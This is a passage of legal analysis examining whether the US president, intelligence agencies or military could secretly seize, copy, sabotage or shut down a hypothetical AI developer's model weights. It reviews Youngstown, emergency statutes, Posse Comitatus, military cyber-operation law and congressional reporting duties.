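If Corvane sued in secret, it could get a real hearing, but nobody else would know about it. Yahoo did this in 2007, when the government ordered it to help with warrantless surveillance of foreigners abroad. It argued before the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court and an appeals court, and lost in 2008. The government had threatened it with fines of $250,000 a day. The public did not learn until 2013 that the company was Yahoo. Other companies that received similar orders in those years could not join the case or learn from Yahoo's arguments.

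Corvane would also have commercial reasons to comply. It might need export licenses for its next model, or want to sell to the agencies it was considering suing. Rozenshtein reported that both Anthropic and the government wanted to settle the June dispute quickly. Corvane might accept a private deal within a week, in which case no judge would decide whether Commerce had the power to send the letter.

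## Could the president or the military act without these laws?

The government might claim that it needs no statute to secretly order Corvane to stop training. Presidents have claimed that the Constitution itself lets them act in a crisis. Congress has also passed emergency statutes that give a president extra powers, and separate laws govern what the armed forces may do at home. If any of these allowed the government to skip the usual procedures, the limits in other laws would protect Corvane much less.

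### The steel seizure of 1952

In April 1952, during the Korean War, the steelworkers' union called a nationwide strike. President Truman believed a stoppage would endanger the war effort, so a few hours before the strike was to begin, he ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take over most of the country's steel mills. Truman reported the seizure to Congress the next morning, and Congress took no action.

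The steel companies sued. Milestone Documents' *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer* recounts how a Justice Department lawyer, Holmes Baldridge, told the trial judge that courts could not control a president's use of emergency power. The government also had to explain why Truman had not used the seizure procedure in the Defense Production Act, which it called "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis.

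The U.S. Supreme Court ended the seizure after 55 days in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that the president's power had to come from an act of Congress or the Constitution. No statute authorized the seizure, and in 1947 Congress had rejected an amendment that would have allowed such seizures in emergencies. The president's command of the armed forces also did not let him take private property to keep a labor dispute from stopping production.

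In his *Youngstown* concurrence, Justice Jackson offered a more flexible test, which courts and government lawyers still use. A president who acts with Congress's permission has the most power. If Congress has neither granted nor denied a power, the president is in a "zone of twilight", where the result may depend more on events than on legal theory. A president who defies Congress has the least power, and can win only if the Constitution puts the matter beyond Congress's control. Jackson placed the steel seizure in this last group because Congress had provided other ways to take over a plant.

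### Jackson's test and model weights

Suppose the president orders the NSA to copy Corvane's weights, erase the originals and tell nobody. No statute authorizes this. A government lawyer would try to place the order in the zone of twilight, arguing that Congress has passed no law about seizing model weights. The emergency powers in the AI bills of 2026 are still proposals.

The better view is that the president would be defying Congress. Jackson asked whether Congress had legislated on seizing industrial property, not whether it had a policy on steel. Congress has likewise legislated on breaking into computers and on searching property for foreign intelligence, and it made both criminal unless officials have legal authority.

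The government has one helpful judicial statement. In 2002 the court that hears FISA appeals took for granted that the president may search for foreign intelligence without a warrant, and said that FISA could not encroach on that power. The remark did not decide the case, and it concerned gathering intelligence, so it might help the government defend copying the weights but not erasing them.

In the disguised pressure case, a president who used the CIA would again be defying Congress, which barred the agency from internal security functions in 1947. A president who used another agency might have a better argument that the action falls in the zone of twilight. If no statute supports the order, the secret order case is the closest to Truman's, because the president would be making a rule for a private business and then enforcing it. Corvane would also know whom to sue, as the steel companies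 did.

*Youngstown* left room for some emergency powers. Justice Tom Clark agreed that a president must follow any procedure Congress has laid down for a crisis, but wrote that without one, the president's power depends on how grave the situation is. Justice Harold Burton did not decide what a president could do about an imminent invasion or threatened attack, and three dissenters would have upheld the seizure. The government could compare the theft of a dangerous model to a threatened attack. That comparison would be weak for ordinary espionage, but much stronger if the thief planned to use the model against power stations within days.

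### Paying for what the government takes

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. Justice William Douglas treated this as a limit on the president's power. Only Congress can raise money, he reasoned, so only Congress can authorize a seizure that the government will have to pay for. His argument lost some force in 1956, when Congress created a permanent fund for paying court judgments. But the fund pays only after an owner wins a judgment, and a company that doesn't know about a seizure won't sue.

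If the government occupied the data center outside Tulsa, even for a week, Corvane would have a strong claim for compensation. The weights would probably count as property too, because the Supreme Court held in 1984 that the Fifth Amendment can protect trade secrets. If the government copied the weights, Corvane's loss would be harder to value, since it would still have the original.

The government's best precedent for erasing the weights is *United States v. Caltex*, also from 1952. In December 1941 the Army destroyed oil companies' depots in Manila as Japanese troops approached, and the Court held that the government owed nothing for them. The NSA would also be destroying property to keep it from a foreign power. But the Army acted in a war zone days before the enemy captured the city, and it told the companies what it was doing.

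Corvane might find it harder to get paid for an illegal seizure than for a legal one. Black noted that earlier cases had cast doubt on whether owners could recover compensation when officials took property unlawfully. The Court therefore did not make the steel companies wait and sue for money.

### Emergency statutes

A catalogue the Brennan Center finished in 2018 lists more than a hundred statutory powers that become available when a president declares a national emergency. The *National Emergencies Act* (1976) sets the conditions for using most of them. The president must declare the emergency, send the proclamation to Congress immediately and publish it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The president must also name the statutes that officials will use, either in the declaration or in a published executive order. The emergency lapses after a year unless the president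 publishes a renewal.

These rules would make a new emergency about AI public, but not necessarily every order issued under it. The act lets the president send significant orders to Congress confidentially "where appropriate". A president could also use an emergency already in force, such as the one President Obama declared in 2015 over foreign hacking. Corvane might then receive a private order whose only public basis was a declaration more than a decade old.

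Such an order would most likely rely on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which covers unusual and extraordinary threats that come wholly or largely from outside the United States. It lets the president block or regulate transactions involving property in which a foreign country or national has "any interest". In February 2026, the Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs, because a power to "regulate" imports does not include a power to tax them.

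That ruling would leave the president with considerable power over Corvane's foreign business. The Court described IEEPA as a tool for sanctioning foreign actors and controlling Americans engaged in foreign commerce. The president could probably stop Corvane from serving a foreign army, or freeze the foreign investment fund's shares. It is less clear that the fund's minority stake gives it an interest in the weights, since shareholders do not normally own a company's assets. IEEPA generally lets the government freeze property but not take ownership of it, and none of its listed powers appears to permit sabotaging a file. If the threat came only from American criminals, IEEPA would not apply.

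Chief Justice John Roberts would have gone further and required clear permission from Congress for extraordinary powers, even under an emergency statute. He quoted Jackson's warning that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026) explains that this part of his opinion is not binding because only two other justices joined it. But the other three justices in the majority reached the same result by reading the statute in the ordinary way. A lawyer who claimed that IEEPA authorizes breaking into American networks would have trouble persuading either group.

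The Court also narrowed a precedent that supporters of presidential power often cite. In 1981 it had let President Reagan suspend Americans' legal claims against Iran as part of a deal President Carter had made to free American hostages. No statute expressly allowed the suspension, but the Court upheld it partly because Congress seemed to accept such actions. In its 2026 opinion, the Court called the 1981 decision "exceedingly narrow".

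Another statute, 47 U.S.C. § 606, comes closer to a shutdown power. It lets a president close or take control of communications facilities after issuing a proclamation. Congress wrote it in the 1930s and 1940s for radio, telephones and telegraphs. The legal definition of wire communication includes equipment and services incidental to sending messages, so it could well cover the internet connections at Corvane's data center. The chips that train the model fit the definition much less well because they perform calculations rather than carry messages.

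Presidents also keep unpublished draft orders, known as presidential emergency action documents, ready to sign in a crisis. Officials began preparing them under President Eisenhower, with nuclear war in mind. The government has never released a current one, and no statute specifically requires it to show them to Congress. Records from the George W. Bush Library indicate that officials worked on at least one draft that used § 606.

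A draft order creates no new legal power. Even after the president signs it, the order needs a basis in a statute or the Constitution, and it must meet any condition in the statute it relies on. The concern is that lawyers may have settled doubtful questions in private years earlier, allowing a president to sign within minutes, before anyone has time to object.

| Power | Public step the president must take | What could stay private | What it could do to Corvane |
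|---|---|---|---|
| IEEPA | Declare an emergency, or use one already declared | Individual orders | Restrict foreign customers and investors |
| § 606, radio | Proclaim a war, a threat of war or another national emergency | Details of an order | Close its wireless links |
| § 606, wire | Proclaim a war or a threat of war | Details of an order | Close its internet connections, or let an agency run them for compensation |
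| Draft emergency order | Whatever the underlying statute requires | The draft, until the president uses it | Depends on the underlying statute |
| Constitutional power alone | None | Everything | Anything the president claims, until a court stops it |

Courts can review the use of emergency powers, as the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergency Powers* notes, but review takes time. The president imposed the first IEEPA tariffs in February 2025. Lower courts ruled against them but paused their own decisions, so the tariffs stayed in force until the Supreme Court ruled a year later. A year-long shutdown could ruin an AI developer even if the company eventually won in court.

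### Troops at the data center

The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to use the armed forces to enforce the law unless the Constitution or an act of Congress expressly allows it, so soldiers could not normally search the Tulsa data center for evidence of a crime or enforce an export order there.

The act is less useful against secret sabotage, because the government would say that it was defending the country, not enforcing a law. In a 2025 Supreme Court case about National Guard troops in Illinois, it similarly argued that protecting federal staff and property does not count as executing the laws. Corvane's building is not federal property, but officials could also describe keeping Corvane's weights from a foreign spy as protection.

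Jackson's view of the president's military role would help Corvane. He would give a commander in chief the widest latitude to use force against the outside world, but not when the president turned it inward because of a lawful economic dispute. The secret entry case falls between the two, since the threat is foreign but the property belongs to an American company that has done nothing wrong.

The main exception to the Posse Comitatus Act is the Insurrection Act, which lets the president send troops when a state asks for help against an insurrection. The president can also send them without a request in some cases, such as when a rebellion or unlawful obstruction makes it impracticable to enforce federal law through the courts. Before using troops, the president must issue a proclamation ordering the insurgents to disperse, so the operation could not begin in secret. Corvane is also not in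 rebellion. If its guards kept federal marshals out by force, the act might apply, but the dispute would already be public.

### Military hackers

The armed forces could also enter Corvane's network without sending anyone to Tulsa. One officer normally heads both the NSA and Cyber Command, the military's force for computer operations, so the president could move the operation from one to the other without changing who is in charge.

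Using the military for a cyber operation could remove the need for a finding. Under the U.S. Code's *Authorities concerning military cyber operations*, 10 U.S.C. § 394, a clandestine military operation in cyberspace counts as a traditional military activity, which the covert action definition excludes. The law professor Robert Chesney explains in *The Domestic Legal Framework for US Military Cyber Operations* (2020) that years of argument inside the executive branch over this point frustrated Congress, so it defined "clandestine" to include operations that the government does not intend to acknowledge. Either the president or the defense secretary must authorize the operation, but need not do so in writing.

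Even if the covert action statute reaches domestic operations with a foreign aim, it may not reach military cyber operations. If § 394 covers domestic targets, Cyber Command could sabotage Corvane's model to keep it from a foreign army without the presidential finding that the NSA would need.

Section 394 does not limit operations to foreign networks, but it refers to operations "when appropriately authorized" and does not itself authorize any particular one. Congress used narrower language when it expressly permitted action. A 2018 provision on hacking by Russia, China, North Korea and Iran and a 2022 provision on attacks against critical infrastructure both refer to "foreign cyberspace".

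Government lawyers could argue that Congress could have written "foreign" in § 394 and chose not to. Corvane could reply that a rule for classifying military operations does not permit the military to break into an American company. Corvane's argument is stronger, especially since § 394 mentions Americans as victims the military should defend from foreign hackers.

Chesney also describes the executive branch's view that a military operation needs approval from Congress only if it amounts to "war", and that this depends heavily on the danger to American troops. Almost no cyber operation would count as war by itself under that test. But the test is about how the president and Congress divide power over military operations, and it does not override the Fourth Amendment or the federal hacking law.

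### Would the defense committees hear?

Military cyber operations have their own reporting rules. Under 10 U.S.C. § 395, the defense secretary must report a "sensitive military cyber operation" in writing within 48 hours afterward. The notice goes to the armed services and appropriations committees of both chambers, not the intelligence committees. The term covers only operations that the armed forces intend to have an effect against a foreign terrorist organization or a country, including its armed forces and proxies. The operation must also meet a further test, such as a medium or high probability of unwanted detection, unless the secretary decides to report it anyway.

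An operation aimed only at Corvane falls outside § 395, because an American company is neither a country nor a foreign terrorist organization. Section 395 could apply if a foreign army already used the model and Cyber Command corrupted it to weaken that army. The intended effect would then arguably be against a foreign country, even though the altered files would be in Oklahoma. Gaining access only for later use might not trigger § 395 in any case. Ali (2019) argues in *The Bloody Nose* that § 395 leaves the oversight of some preparatory cyber operations unchanged.

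Two related reporting duties are not limited to foreign operations. Section 394 requires the defense secretary to brief the committees each quarter on any military operation in cyberspace, which would include one against Corvane. Section 396 requires notice within 48 hours after the military uses a cyber tool as a weapon, but only if it has approved the tool for that use under international law. A program that quietly changes a few numbers in a file might never have gone through that approval, so the committees could learn of the sabotage months later, at a routine briefing. They would also have to recognize that the target was American.

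### The October 2001 memo

Government lawyers have made much broader claims about military power at home. On October 23, 2001, six weeks after the September 11 attacks, John Yoo and Robert Delahunty wrote a secret memo for the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which interprets the law for the executive branch. They concluded that the president could use the military against terrorists inside the United States, that the Posse Comitatus Act did not forbid this, and that the Fourth Amendment did not apply to such operations. They added that the needs of war could override freedom of speech and the press.

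The New York Times reported in 2009 that Vice President Dick Cheney and others had cited the memo in 2002 when they proposed using troops to arrest terrorism suspects near Buffalo. President George W. Bush decided against using troops, and the FBI made the arrests.

In October 2008 Steven Bradbury, who then led the office, wrote that officials should not treat the memo as authoritative for any purpose. The original memo stayed secret for more than seven years, until the department published both documents in March 2009, and no court ever ruled on it.

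The office that issued the memo later disowned it, so it is poor evidence of what the law allows. It is still good evidence of what lawyers may approve in secret when they are frightened and expect no judge to check their work. Yoo and Delahunty could also point to Congress's recent vote to authorize force against those responsible for the attacks, and Congress has taken no such vote about AI. But Bradbury's disavowal was only an internal document, and a later head of the office could write another memo like the first.

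### Speed and secrecy

The executive branch's best argument starts with a real emergency. Suppose the NSA learns on a Friday night that an engineer at Corvane will send the weights to a foreign spy service before morning. Once the weights are copied, nobody can get them back. A warning to the company might reach the engineer, Congress could not pass a law in time, and a public proclamation would reveal to the spy service that its plan had failed. The Supreme Court accepted in 1863 that a president must resist an attack without waiting for Congress. On this view, stopping the transfer would be part of the president's most basic duty, even if the paperwork was not ready.

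Existing law lets officials act faster than this argument suggests. A judge can issue a search warrant by telephone. In an emergency, the attorney general can approve a FISA search of a foreign agent's property before applying to the court, as long as the application follows within seven days. Agents can arrest the engineer without a warrant if they have probable cause. None of these powers allows sabotage, but officials don't need it to stop the theft. They could ask a trusted Corvane executive to disconnect the servers for the night.

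The need for secrecy is also narrower than the argument implies. It justifies hiding the plan from the engineer and perhaps, for a few hours, from the rest of Corvane, but not from a judge with a security clearance or the intelligence committees. A threat that will pass by morning also does not justify leaving a model secretly damaged for months.

The president's case would be strongest if the spies controlled Corvane's communications and nobody at the company could safely take a call. A court might then excuse a brief interruption of the data center's connections, on the reasoning Justice Clark used in the 1952 steel seizure case. But Truman told Congress within a day of seizing the mills in wartime, and a president who cut off one building on Friday night could also tell Congress within a day.
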